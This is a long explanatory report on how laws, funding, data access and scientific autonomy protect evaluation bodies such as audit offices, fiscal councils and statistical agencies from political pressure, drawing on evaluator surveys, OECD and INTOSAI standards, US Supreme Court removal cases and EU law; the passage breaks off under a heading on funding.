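# Protecting independent evaluation bodies from political control: law, funding, data access and scientific freedom

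## What independent evaluation bodies do and how governments can pressure them

An evaluation body is an organisation that assesses policies, public finances or technologies and reports what it finds. Most democracies have several. Some check ministries' accounts; others forecast the budget deficit, count the unemployed or work out whether a programme reduced crime. Governments fund nearly all of this work, and much of it concerns their own performance, so evaluators often depend for their salaries on the people whose policies they judge. Lawmakers rely on four protections to keep evaluations honest: a basis in law, secure funding, a right to data, and freedom over methods and publication.

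An audit office, also known as a supreme audit institution, is a country's highest public auditor and mostly reviews past spending. The United Kingdom's National Audit Office checks how departments spent public money and whether the public got value for it. A fiscal council is a public body that independently assesses government budgets and forecasts, mostly looking ahead. Fiscal councils include parliamentary budget offices such as the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills. According to the *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, these offices may give lawmakers early estimates that stay confidential until the proposal becomes public.

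Statistical agencies, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, produce the figures on jobs and prices that other evaluators need. They do not judge policies, but a bad unemployment figure can still embarrass a government. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2021) advises keeping these agencies separate from units that make or enforce policy.

Other evaluation bodies sit inside the organisation whose work they assess. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, for example, runs its own research centre with about 100 staff and 12 million euros a year. International organisations also have evaluation units, such as the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. Under the criteria of the Evaluation Cooperation Group (ECG), a network of such units at development banks, a unit should report to the head or the governing board of its organisation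 and stay outside the management line of the programmes it assesses. Since 2023 several governments have also set up institutes that test artificial intelligence systems. These institutes depend largely on private companies for the models and records they need.

### Why governments pay for critics and then lean on them

A government needs to know whether a programme works before it spends more on it, and it needs other people to believe the answer. Voters, lenders and opposition parties have little reason to trust a finance ministry's praise of its own budget. A fiscal council's agreement is more useful to the minister because the council could have disagreed. Sometimes evaluation is compulsory. Many large British programmes must be evaluated as part of their agreement with the Treasury, according to *Evaluation under contract. Government pressure and the production of policy research* by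 the LSE GV314 Group, a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics. The group also found little sign that departments avoid awkward subjects altogether. Of 215 published evaluations, 27 per cent covered pilot projects and 44 per cent covered policies less than three years old, which reflect on the government of the day and not on its predecessors.

Credibility makes an evaluation useful to clients, but it also gives them a reason to manipulate it. Emrich (2014), in *Evaluation zwischen Angebot und Nachfrage*, models a commissioned evaluation as a game in which client and researcher each choose between honest research and steered results. A client who wants only confirmation does best to hire a researcher with a record of honesty, because that reputation makes steered results more useful. The client then withholds and filters information, and the researcher can go on believing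 that the work is sound. Emrich assumes these preferences rather than observing them, but the model explains why a good reputation alone does not protect an evaluation from manipulation.

Governments also have reasons not to interfere. Biased evidence is useless for designing the next policy, and news of attempted interference can do more damage than the critical report would have. Officials within the same government can also behave differently. Academics told the LSE group about research managers inside departments who shielded them from policy officials, and about steering meetings attended by people whose livelihoods depended on the scheme under review. They trusted ministers least. Only 4 per cent of 182 academics agreed that ministers will act on social research that runs counter to their views.

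### Six channels of pressure

Suppose an institute with 100 staff and a budget of 12 million a year assesses the policies of the ministry that funds it. It was created by ministerial order, and the ministry sets its budget every year. The institute is about to report that the ministry's job-training scheme does not help people find work. A minister who wants to avoid the bad publicity can put pressure on the institute in six ways.

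| Channel | What the ministry does to the invented institute | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Replaces the director | Removal protection: a rule that a minister can dismiss the head only for stated causes such as misconduct |
| Budget | Cuts 1.2 million from next year's budget, the cost of ten posts at 120,000 each | Multi-year funding: a budget fixed in advance for several years, so that one report cannot trigger a cut |
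| Withheld data | Refuses to hand over employment records, or sends them too late | Right of access: a legal power to obtain data from whoever holds them, with a deadline and a remedy for refusal |
| Steering of questions and methods | Asks for a survey of trainees' satisfaction instead of a comparison with people outside the scheme | Scientific autonomy: a body's freedom to choose its methods, draw its conclusions and publish them |
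| Delayed publication | Holds the report until parliament has voted on the scheme | Scientific autonomy, with release dates that the ministry cannot move |
| Abolition | Closes the institute or merges it into a department | A mandate in a statute or constitution, which a minister cannot change alone |

Steering is the hardest of these to see from outside, because the finished report may answer its question accurately. One academic told the LSE group that officials had ruled out a realistic control group for an experiment, which left a result "not worth having". Another said officials had changed the whole sample of case studies, which brought in more people sympathetic to the policy. Ministries can also tighten control without interfering in any single report. The National Academies warn of "layering", in which a department moves its statistical agency down the hierarchy, so that more officials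 can try to control it.

Governments that lose one means of pressure may turn to another. *Die Beeinflussung in der Evaluationstätigkeit in der Schweiz* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) reports one Swiss evaluator's opinion that clients have less need to tamper with findings because federal contract terms let them block publication. If this is right, guaranteeing publication without protecting methods would give a ministry more reason to interfere earlier, while the researchers are still at work.

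### Independence on paper and in daily work

Formal independence is the freedom from outside control that laws and rules grant a body, and actual independence is the freedom it has in its daily work. *Policy research under pressure*, a study of the Dutch research centre, calls these "independence-in-the-books" and "independence-in-action" and treats each as affecting the other. A director can cite a statute when an official applies pressure, but the statute weakens if the director never cites it. Informal factors such as professional norms, reputation and relations with parliament matter a great deal. In OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), which the OECD wrote with a development body of the world's audit offices, 58 per cent of the factors that 50 audit offices named as strengthening their independence were informal. The ECG also includes "behavioural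 independence", a body's ability and willingness to issue uncompromising reports.

Officials can contact evaluators without threatening that freedom. A client who corrects a wrong date or explains how a programme works helps the evaluator. Undue influence is pressure meant to change methods, findings or publication for political or commercial reasons. Pleger and Sager therefore sort influence by whether it helps or harms the research and whether it is open or hidden. In doubtful cases, Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023), in *Don’t you forget about me*, ask whether the client knows that they are exerting influence, whether the consequences lower the quality of the evaluation, and whether the consequences violate scientific standards. The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence.

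The LSE group's framework distinguishes four relationships between government and researchers, based on whether government puts pressure on researchers and whether researchers give in.

- **Servitude:** government leans and researchers give way. Officials told one academic at the outset that the report was to prove a programme cost-effective, and the team "had to try to show it in a good light".
- **Docility:** government does not lean, but researchers give way anyway. The housing researcher C. Allen confessed in 2005 to having become "docile" after years of dependence on funders, with an instinct for keeping them satisfied.
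- **Resistance:** government leans and researchers stand firm. One team received requests for wording that suited a political agenda, accepted the changes that the data allowed and refused the others.
- **Collegiality:** government does not lean and researchers do not give way. One respondent often reached critical results and found civil servants open to them, even as those officials wondered how to square them with ministers' expectations.

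Real projects are harder to sort than these examples because a good policy deserves a favourable report, so the report alone doesn't show how it came about. When the group divided 173 respondents by the pressure they had met and the verdict they had reached, each of the four categories held between 21 and 29 per cent of them. The group called it "wholly misleading" to read those categories as the four relationships.

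The group found a clearer pattern when it compared the stages of each project. Where researchers alone had set the research questions, 23 per cent of reports supported the policy, compared with 50 per cent where government had set them and 57 per cent where both had worked on them together. Contact during the project and requests for changes to the draft made no comparable difference. The group concluded that servitude arises mainly at the start, when officials specify the research, while collegiality prevails during the work and resistance during the drafting. Another possible explanation is that departments leave the questions open mainly when they expect trouble or know little about a policy. The group could not check this by comparing departments or topics because of the promise of anonymity.

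### How often evaluators meet pressure

Most of what researchers know about how often evaluators face pressure comes from surveys in four countries. In the United States, *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) reports a survey of a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, 37 per cent of whom responded. Of the about 950 respondents, 42 per cent had faced pressure to misrepresent findings, and 70 per cent of those had faced it more than once. Clients usually wanted results to look more positive or less negative. Respondents believed that the pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16 per cent of episodes.

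The British survey, published by the LSE group in 2014, went to 357 academics who had recently done commissioned research for government, and just over 200 replied. When the draft was ready, 46 per cent received no request for substantial changes, 33 per cent received one or two, and 19 per cent received more. Of the 89 people who received requests, 74 per cent reached a compromise, 20 per cent made the changes and 5 per cent made none. *Policy research under pressure* cites the survey for the claim that only 17 per cent of respondents had experienced no pressure. That overstates the case, because the LSE group counted government involvement in developing the research questions as one of three signs of pressure, and a client can help frame a question without exerting undue influence.

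German evaluators reported the most frequent interference. Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke (2011), in *Unabhängigkeit von Evaluationen*, found that influence was common but usually subtle. Emrich reprints their figures for some 170 evaluators. Only 12 per cent had never faced a demand to reword sentences and only 25 per cent had never faced one for more positive results, whereas 74 per cent had never faced one for more negative results. In Switzerland, half of the evaluators who answered, 61 of 123, had faced pressure. Pleger and Sager (2016), in *Don’t tell me cause it hurts*, add that clients had asked 60 per cent of respondents to distort the content of their results. Many Swiss respondents described subtler pressure, such as a wish, a hint about how another evaluator had handled the matter, or endless polishing of a questionnaire.

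Pleger, Sager and colleagues (2017) compared the four surveys in *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators Than Others?* In every country, the main source of pressure was the person who had commissioned the evaluation. Pressure seemed more common in Germany than in the other countries, but German evaluators were no more likely to give in to it, which Pleger and colleagues tentatively attribute to professional principle. The ranking of countries deserves little weight because the surveys used different questions and sampled different groups.

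Self-selection probably inflates all of these figures, because an evaluator with a grievance has more reason to answer a survey about pressure. Roughly 400 people reported pressure in Morris and Clark's American survey, so even if no non-respondent had experienced any, the share would still be close to one in six. Academics probably under-report giving way to pressure, because they depend on their reputation for independence. The LSE group avoided that problem by coding published reports. Reports by government's own researchers were positive in 62 per cent of cases, against 58 per cent for private consultants and 52 per cent for university academics, but the numbers were too small for the differences to be statistically significant.

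*Prone to Pressure* (Social Science Space, 2016), by two of the researchers behind the comparison, acknowledges that there is little evidence on the commissioners' side. Schmidli and colleagues later sought more in the United States, but writing to more than 55,000 addresses yielded only 62 usable cases, too few to be representative. Clients with more experience and more knowledge of evaluation standards were more likely to exert helpful influence, while dissatisfied clients were more likely to exert harmful influence. An earlier Swiss survey had found that clients often did not know that evaluators felt pressured, but American evaluators believed that in nearly 40 per cent of episodes the client knew the request meant misrepresentation. The remedy depends on whether clients understand the research, since training can help those who don't, but only rules with consequences will restrain those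 who do.

All four surveys cover mainly people who work under contract and may worry about getting the next one. Governments have other ways to pressure a permanent body with its own statute, and the pressure is not necessarily weaker. In a 2023 survey of 166 audit offices, 44 per cent reported interference in their budget process.

### The OECD principles and the Mexico Declaration

Most designs for such bodies draw on two international standards. One is the set of 22 principles for fiscal councils that the OECD adopted in 2014. They cover local ownership, independence and non-partisanship, mandate, resources, relationship with the legislature, access to information, transparency, communications, and external evaluation. Several directly address the ways governments can apply pressure. Legislation should specify the leaders' terms and the grounds and process for dismissal, and should guarantee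 full and timely access to information. A council should be able to start work on its own initiative, choose its own programme within its mandate and publish under its own name, with formal release dates for major reports. The principles are less firm on funding, where multi-year commitments "may further enhance" independence.

Audit offices have the Mexico Declaration, which their world association, the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions, adopted in 2007 to turn the broad ideas of its Lima Declaration of 1977 into something measurable. It has eight principles:

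1. an effective legal framework, and its application in practice;
2. independence for the heads of audit offices, with security of tenure and legal immunity in the normal course of their duties;
3. a broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out;
4. unrestricted access to information;
5. the right and the obligation to report;
6. freedom to decide the content and timing of reports and to publish them;
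7. effective follow-up on recommendations;
8. financial and administrative autonomy, with adequate staff and money.

The Mexico Declaration calls for unrestricted access to information, whereas the OECD accepts restrictions, such as for taxpayer confidentiality or national security, as long as legislation defines them. The declaration lets audit offices choose when to publish, but the OECD says fiscal councils should commit to dates in advance. Their reports have to reach parliament in time for the budget debate, and a flexible date could lead people to suspect that it was chosen to favour one party. The OECD also recommends that outside experts review a council's work, and it advises against giving a council any role in making policy.

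Neither text binds governments. The OECD only recommends that members take its principles into account, and it concedes that other arrangements may serve some countries equally well. Auditors themselves wrote the Mexico Declaration, although two United Nations resolutions have since acknowledged the importance of their independence. Neither text applies directly to the invented institute, which is not a fiscal council or an audit office. Its designers would have to borrow from both texts, starting with a statute to replace the ministerial order.

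## Writing independence into law: mandate, appointment and removal

The text that creates an evaluation body sets out who can close it, whom it reports to, what it may study and who can dismiss its head. A gap in any of these provisions can undo the others. For example, a guaranteed right to publish does little to protect a director whom the minister can dismiss at will.

### Constitution, statute or ministerial order

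A ministerial order is the quickest way to set up an institute. It can take only weeks, and the minister can then see how the institute works and adjust its tasks without waiting for parliament. The US Commerce Department also created CAISI, the centre that tests AI systems, without a statute. But the minister can also withdraw the order, usually without a vote or a debate.

Agreements between an agency and its department are no firmer. Citro, Auerbach and colleagues (2022), in *What Protects the Autonomy of the Federal Statistical Agencies*, compared the legal protections of the 13 principal US statistical agencies and found that several rely on memoranda of understanding. These help when newly appointed officials do not know what a statistical agency is for, but they are not legally binding. A department may even ignore its own regulations. In 2018 the US Department of Agriculture announced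 that it would relocate its Economic Research Service, ignoring its internal procedure for reorganisations, which provided for approval by Congress. The service lost two thirds of its staff after the move to Kansas City.

A government must win a public vote in the legislature before it can change rules set by statute, which gives the opposition and the press time to object. But parliaments rarely find time to update statutes. The 1902 act that made the US Census Bureau permanent still provides for copyists, watchmen and charwomen. Wording also matters. Lynn Woodworth, who ran the National Center for Education Statistics until 2021, asked the agency above his to leave certain decisions to him, citing a White House directive that such powers "should" go to the statistical agency. The higher agency refused, in effect because the directive did not use the word "shall".

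A constitution is harder to change than a statute, and many countries name their audit office in theirs. This suits a body whose task will stay much the same for decades, but is less suitable for a young institute because mistakes in the text are also hard to correct. A common compromise is to put the body's existence and independence in the constitution and leave the details to a statute.

### Under parliament, under a ministry or outside the state

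A body inside a ministry is close to the officials who make policy and hold the data. The National Academies recommend that the head of a statistical agency report directly to the secretary of the department, so that the head can explain the agency's role to each new secretary in person. But the agency may also depend on the department for services. Erica Groshen, who led the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 2013 to 2017, has described how a department that shares computer systems with its statistical agency can respond to a refusal with poor service or higher charges. This risk varies with the parent body. Charles Rothwell, a former director of the National Center for Health Statistics, told Citro and colleagues that he had no concern about his agency using the computing systems of its parent, a scientific agency, and that the move had freed money for other work.

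Placing an evaluation body under parliament removes it from the minister's control and gives its reports a natural audience. This works best where different parties can control parliament and the government, as in the United States. In most parliamentary systems the governing parties also hold the majority, so a body that answers to the majority may gain little independence from the government. Drafters can reduce this problem by requiring the opposition's consent to appointments.

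A foundation or university institute outside the state has the most formal independence, because no minister appoints its director. But it lacks legal powers to obtain data and often depends on government contracts for income. Surveys of contract researchers in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States show how much pressure clients can put on researchers through contracts.

### The mandate and the right to start work unasked

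A mandate should list the body's tasks, because a ministry can otherwise silence it by requesting no work. A right to start studies on its own initiative also prevents this. Suppose a statute replaces the ministerial order that set up a hypothetical institute. The statute could require the institute to evaluate the ministry's job-training scheme every four years, let parliamentary committees request other studies, and let the institute choose how to use its remaining capacity. Neither the minister nor a timid director could then drop the evaluation of the scheme.

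The case against a wide mandate is that elected politicians have a legitimate say in what the public pays to find out. When the first Trump administration tried to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, the law gave the decision to the Secretary of Commerce, not the Census Bureau. Citro and colleagues favour much stronger protections, but they doubt that Congress would want the bureau's director to have the final word on what the census asks. An agency's control over its methods is easier to defend, since politicians have no comparable claim to choose the sampling technique.

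### Appointments, terms and dismissal

Under the simplest rule, the minister appoints the head and is clearly responsible for a bad choice. But this lets the person under evaluation pick the evaluator. Requiring approval by a parliamentary committee makes a partisan choice harder, though it can end in deadlock and leave the post vacant. Writing professional qualifications into the law narrows the field without creating a veto. Protecting only the head may not be enough. During preparations for the 2020 census, the administration placed three additional political appointees inside the Census Bureau, and its director had no legal authority over staffing on which to base an objection.

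Terms protect a board when they are long and staggered, so that seats fall vacant one after another. If terms expire at even intervals, a government in office for G years fills G/T of the seats, where T is the length of a term in years. To keep one government from filling half the board, T must be more than twice G. If the invented institute has a board of five with five-year terms, a minister who serves four years will fill four seats. With ten-year terms, the same minister will fill two. The governors of the US Federal Reserve, the central bank, have staggered 14-year terms, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). The board has seven seats, so a four-year presidency brings two vacancies unless a governor leaves early.

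Long terms keep a poor appointee in office for years and leave a new government with people it would not have chosen. Renewable terms are shorter but give the holder a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. James Madison wanted this effect when he proposed in 1789 that the comptroller of the US Treasury serve a fixed number of years. He argued that the comptroller would depend on the Senate, which would have to consent to each new term.

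These safeguards fail if the minister can end a term at will, so drafters add removal protection. Narrow grounds for removal, such as serious misconduct or incapacity, protect the head best. Wider grounds such as "inefficiency" make it easier to remove a head who does the job badly, but also one whose reports displease the minister. Procedure can matter as much as the grounds. The law can require written reasons, access to the evidence, time to answer it, and a decision by someone other than the minister.

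### The Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill

The OECD's *Northern Ireland Fiscal Council Bill*, a 2025 submission to the Northern Ireland Assembly's finance committee, compared a bill to give the existing council a basis in law with the OECD's 22 principles for fiscal councils. It found the bill well aligned with ten principles, partly aligned with four and poorly aligned with seven. The remaining principle, on broad national support, did not apply to the text of a bill.

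The bill is strongest on the council's work. Clause 2 lists the council's functions and reports and lets it start work on its own initiative. Clause 6 gives it full discretion over how it carries out its functions and keeps it out of policy-making. Reports go to the Assembly, and an independent reviewer must assess the council's performance from time to time. The OECD suggested one change to the mandate, which was that the council should report on each fiscal event and not just once per financial year, because the budget process in Northern Ireland is uncertain.

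The bill's rules on members and staff are weaker. The Department of Finance appoints the chair and members, and the bill sets no professional qualifications for them, though it does set term limits, rules on reappointment and criteria for dismissal. The OECD asked for staggered appointments and said it helps to choose successors before incumbents leave. It also noted that in many countries a second body, such as the parliamentary budget committee, must approve the choice. The council may hire its own staff, but the department must approve their terms of employment, and the council's costs are part of the department's own estimates. The department would therefore have these powers over the body that judges the budget the department prepares.

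The count of ten against seven is therefore a poor guide to how well the council could withstand a hostile minister. It gives a missing clause on media relations the same weight as the missing criteria for choosing the chair. The bill's drafters could fix most of the weak points with a few sentences, and the OECD's proposals would cost almost nothing.

### The dismissal of the US labour statistics chief

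On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the US economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by 125,000 and 133,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the figures "rigged". Eighty-six senators had voted to confirm her, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, and her four-year term had begun in January 2024.

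That term was almost her only protection. The statute gives the commissioner four years in office "unless sooner removed" and names no grounds for removal, so the president did not have to prove any. In 2021 the National Academies had cited her post as an example of an appointment method "widely regarded" as strengthening independence, which combines a fixed term, Senate confirmation and required professional qualifications. They ranked it above the post of head of the Energy Information Administration, who serves at the president's pleasure. But the two posts differ little in how easily a president can dismiss the person who holds them.

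The accusation does not fit the way the bureau works. The American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025) explains that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and does not see them until shortly before their release. According to William Beach, her predecessor and a Trump appointee, hundreds of analysts build the numbers, and about 40 people, who have served under presidents of both parties, complete them. He said the commissioner first sees them on the Wednesday before a Friday release.

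The revisions also had an ordinary cause. Some employers answer the bureau's survey late, so it publishes an early estimate and corrects it twice as more replies arrive. Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counted 10 downward and 26 upward revisions of more than 100,000 jobs over three decades. These facts rule out a commissioner who faked a month's figures, but the wrong commissioner could still do harm over several years by shaping methods and staffing.

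In this case, the routines of the Bureau of Labor Statistics did more to protect its figures than the law did to protect its commissioner. The Economic Policy Institute describes the bureau as working without direction from the Labor Department, but Citro and colleagues found that the statute places it "under the direction of the Secretary of Labor" and lets the secretary publish its statistics as he or she sees fit. The bureau was more independent in practice than in law because successive secretaries held back from using these powers.

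### What the law secures at thirteen agencies

Citro and colleagues assessed each of the 13 agencies on its control over six areas: data collection and analysis, data systems, publication, staffing, budget, and contracts and grants. General rules cover all 13, chiefly a White House directive that Congress partly wrote into law in 2018. Only four agencies have their own statutory protections, and none of the four has strong protection in more than three areas. The table compares these four with the Bureau of Labor Statistics and includes the National Academies' account of how each head takes office.

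| Agency | How the head holds office | What the agency's own statute secures |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Information Administration | President appoints, Senate confirms; serves at the president's pleasure | Strong control over data collection, publication and staffing |
| Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Career civil servant | Strong control over data collection and publication; only a "significant role" in budget and hiring |
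| Bureau of Justice Statistics | President appoints without the Senate | Final authority over grants and contracts |
| Census Bureau | President appoints, Senate confirms; five years, renewable once | Weak wording on staffing; most powers belong to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | President appoints, Senate confirms; four years "unless sooner removed" | Nothing specific |

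An agency's size does not explain how well the law protects it. The Census Bureau, with a budget of $7.5 billion, has the weakest protection of the four, while the transportation bureau, with about 60 staff, has some of the strongest wording. No official can lawfully require the energy agency to submit its reports for approval, but the president can dismiss the agency's head, who signs them.

The paper concludes that the troubles of US statistical agencies arise "largely" from insufficient autonomy. The evidence for this is weaker than the inventory itself. Its authors picked well-known conflicts and asked which protection was missing, but the agencies had so few protections that something was nearly always missing. They concede that no statute would clearly have prevented the relocation of the Economic Research Service, and they reported no biased data at the time of writing. Several of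 them ran these agencies, so they have both knowledge of the subject and a stake in it. Groshen, one of the authors, argues that other strong safeguards can make up for weak statutes. Formal remedies can also be daunting to use. Former heads told the group that they thought of going to the inspector general as "going nuke".

### Trump v. Slaughter and Trump v. Cook

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court sharply limited Congress's power to protect such officials from removal. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds and wrote that their service was inconsistent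 with his administration's priorities.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that this removal protection violates the Constitution. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so needs other officials to use that power on the president's behalf. He argued that voters can hold the president responsible for those officials only if the president can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the First Congress, which in 1789 treated dismissal as part of the president's power, and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a postmaster.

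The obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same clause for the same commission, describing its work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts answered that the commission now makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which is executive power. The court overruled what remained of the 1935 decision.

Justice Sotomayor, with Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented. She found that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing such officials, and that presidents of both parties had signed laws restricting it for more than a century. She accepted accountability to the president as one value among several, alongside stability and impartiality, and thought Congress should weigh them. Presidents already influence such commissions through the budget and the choice of the chair. She also argued that the other safeguards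 depend on removal protection. Without it, the president could dismiss every member of the opposing party despite a limit on each party's seats, and could end a seven-year term at any time.

The second case concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom the president tried to dismiss in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices refused to let him remove her while her lawsuit continues. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority held that "cause" must imply unfitness for the post, and that a wish for a more congenial governor is not enough. Before removal, a governor must receive "some explanation of the evidence at issue, some avenue for a response" and a deadline. The court read this procedure into a statute that says only "for cause", and drafters elsewhere cannot count on a court to do the same.

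The majority also upheld the protection itself. It reasoned that the founders knew what harm even a suspicion of political manipulation of money could do, and that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the country's first two national banks, which operated outside presidential control. Justice Thomas would have struck the protection down, while Justices Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett objected that the court had decided too much too early. Much of the meaning of "cause" remains unsettled. In Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*, a former Treasury official said it was unclear how a second attempt to remove a governor would fare.

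The reasoning about suspicion would apply to employment and inflation figures nearly as well as to interest rates, because markets depend on both. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. But the majority based the exception on a line of historical institutions, and a labour statistics bureau founded in the 1880s has no predecessor of that kind.

### Does a body that only studies and reports escape the ruling?

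Many evaluation bodies make no rules and sue nobody. Their defenders can offer a short argument:

1. The president's right to dismiss at will covers only officials who exercise executive power.
2. To study a subject and report on it is not executive power.
3. The body in question does nothing else.
4. Congress may therefore protect its head from dismissal.

Roberts wrote in the opinion that *Humphrey's Executor* survives to the extent that a body exercising no executive power "need not" fall under the rule. He added that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". But in the same passage he warned Congress not to "foist those agencies upon the President", and he ended the opinion by placing everyone within the president's "general administrative control" under the rule. A body's position in the government may therefore matter as much as its powers. A bureau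 inside the Labor Department, for example, may come under the president's control even if it only compiles statistics.

On reporting, the court cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely aid Congress. Justice Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, but five justices did, so it is the opinion of the court. It is still a thin basis for protecting evaluation bodies, because the court's examples of bodies without executive power are the Boy Scouts, a florists' society and Georgetown University, which hold charters from Congress but do not evaluate government policy. Elsewhere the opinion describes investigative powers as "quintessentially executive". The two passages are consistent if an inquiry that informs lawmakers differs from one that prepares action against a company, but the court did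 not make that distinction. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence, although dissenters have reason to stress how far a ruling reaches.

Whether the body only studies and reports is a question of fact, and the claim that it does is wrong more often than one might expect. The head of the Energy Information Administration can act in the secretary's name to enforce the collection of energy data, and the Bureau of Justice Statistics awards grants. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. Drafters therefore face an awkward choice, because a legal power to demand records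 from companies makes an evaluation body more useful but also makes its head look more like an executive officer.

The argument is strongest for a body that works for Congress and cannot compel anyone outside government, and weak for a bureau inside a department. The court has left the cases in between undecided. Even if the court accepted the argument in full, it would help only where Congress has written removal protection into the statute. The commissioner of labor statistics had no such protection, so the office lost none in *Slaughter*.

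### What American drafters can still do

The safest remaining option is to place the body under Congress, as with the Congressional Budget Office. The president does not control such a body, so the ruling does not apply to it. But it cannot enforce laws, and it depends on Congress, which leaves nobody to protect it if it displeases the majority there. Roberts made the point about dependence on Congress for independent agencies generally, quoting an earlier opinion that insulation from the president often brings "increased subservience to congressional direction".

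Senate confirmation remains lawful and gives senators some influence over who takes office, but it does not protect officials from removal afterwards. McEntarfer was removed despite having been confirmed with 86 votes. In 2012 Congress dropped the confirmation requirement for the heads of the education and justice statistics agencies. Citro and colleagues suspect, but cannot prove, that this contributed to later delays in the justice bureau's publications.

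The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules, which prevent a board from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes, which would require the consent of a member from the minority party. These rules make sense for a regulator, because a president who empties the board also loses the use of its powers. For an evaluation body, they can make interference easier. Suppose the invented institute had a five-member board and needed three members to release a report. A president could block the report on job training by dismissing three of them. A better rule would let the permanent staff publish on fixed dates whether or not the board has a quorum.

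Congress can also let someone other than the president choose the head. The court has previously accepted removal protection for some "inferior officers", who work under a presidential appointee, and *Slaughter* did not decide whether this survives. Career civil servants lead several statistical agencies, an arrangement that the National Academies consider helpful but that has become less secure. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that a 2026 rule could exempt tens of thousands more positions from the usual civil service protections.

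The Census Bureau already has a milder protection, under which the president must give Congress reasons at least 60 days before removing the director. This does not prevent a dismissal, but it makes one slower and more public. It may not survive a court challenge, because the majority treated the removal power as something Congress cannot diminish. Any new protection would also need the president's signature or enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

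### European Union law

By contrast, EU law requires data protection authorities, which investigate and fine companies much as the Federal Trade Commission does, to act with "complete independence". The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, allows their members to be dismissed only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the post.

The EU's Court of Justice has read the requirement strictly. In *Commission v Germany* (2010) it objected to German state governments' supervision of these authorities. The mere risk of interference was enough, without proof that it had happened, because an authority might comply in advance with what its supervisor was likely to want. In *Commission v Austria* (2012) the court found a breach because the authority's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, its managing member was a federal official under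 supervision, and the chancellor had an unconditional right to information about its work.

*Commission v Hungary* (2014) concerned a dismissal carried out through a reorganisation. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, although his six-year term ran until September 2014. The government argued that it had changed the whole institution under a new constitution. The court accepted that a state may choose a new model, but held that it must let the incumbent finish the term, if necessary through transitional rules, because otherwise every holder of the office would face the threat of early removal. The ruling came 27 months after the commissioner had left and less than six months before his term would have expired, and it did not restore him to office.

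Fiscal councils have weaker legal protection. Directive 2024/1265, which EU governments had to put into national law by the end of 2025, requires member states to have independent fiscal institutions with a basis in national law. Governments must choose the institutions' members through transparent procedures, based on experience and competence, and the institutions may not take instructions from budgetary authorities or anyone else. However, the directive does not set a term of office or grounds for dismissal, so a government could comply with its wording and still be free to replace the chair. A court might extend the Hungarian reasoning to fiscal councils, but that reasoning rested on the phrase "complete independence", which the directive does not use. No comparable EU rule covers bodies that evaluate job training or crime policy, like the invented institute.

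### Repeal

No statute can stop a later parliament from repealing it, and a government with enough votes can also amend the constitution to remove any protection it gives. Drafters can make repeal harder by requiring a larger majority, where the constitution allows this. They can also provide that incumbents finish their terms and that the body's tasks pass to an independent successor.

Mexico's National Council for the Evaluation of Social Development Policy (CONEVAL) measured poverty and evaluated social programmes under a 2004 law. A constitutional reform in 2014 declared it autonomous, but Congress never completed the change, and the government could still replace its executive secretary. In July 2019 it replaced Gonzalo Hernández Licona, who had held the post since the council's early years, shortly after he published an article criticising spending cuts. In December 2024 the governing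 coalition used its two-thirds majorities to amend the constitution and abolish CONEVAL, along with several other autonomous bodies.

Its tasks passed in July 2025 to the national statistics institute, INEGI, whose autonomy Citro and colleagues call noteworthy. Poverty measurement therefore did not return to a ministry. But INEGI also runs the household survey behind the poverty figures, so Mexico no longer has a separate public body that works with those data and can question them.

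## Funding the body without giving the funder control

Mexico's governing coalition had to amend the constitution to abolish CONEVAL. A government can usually weaken an evaluation body with much less effort by cutting its budget, which is one line among thousands in the public spending that parliament votes on every year. The head keeps the post and the statute stays in force, but the body has fewer staff to do the work.

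### How a budget becomes a threat

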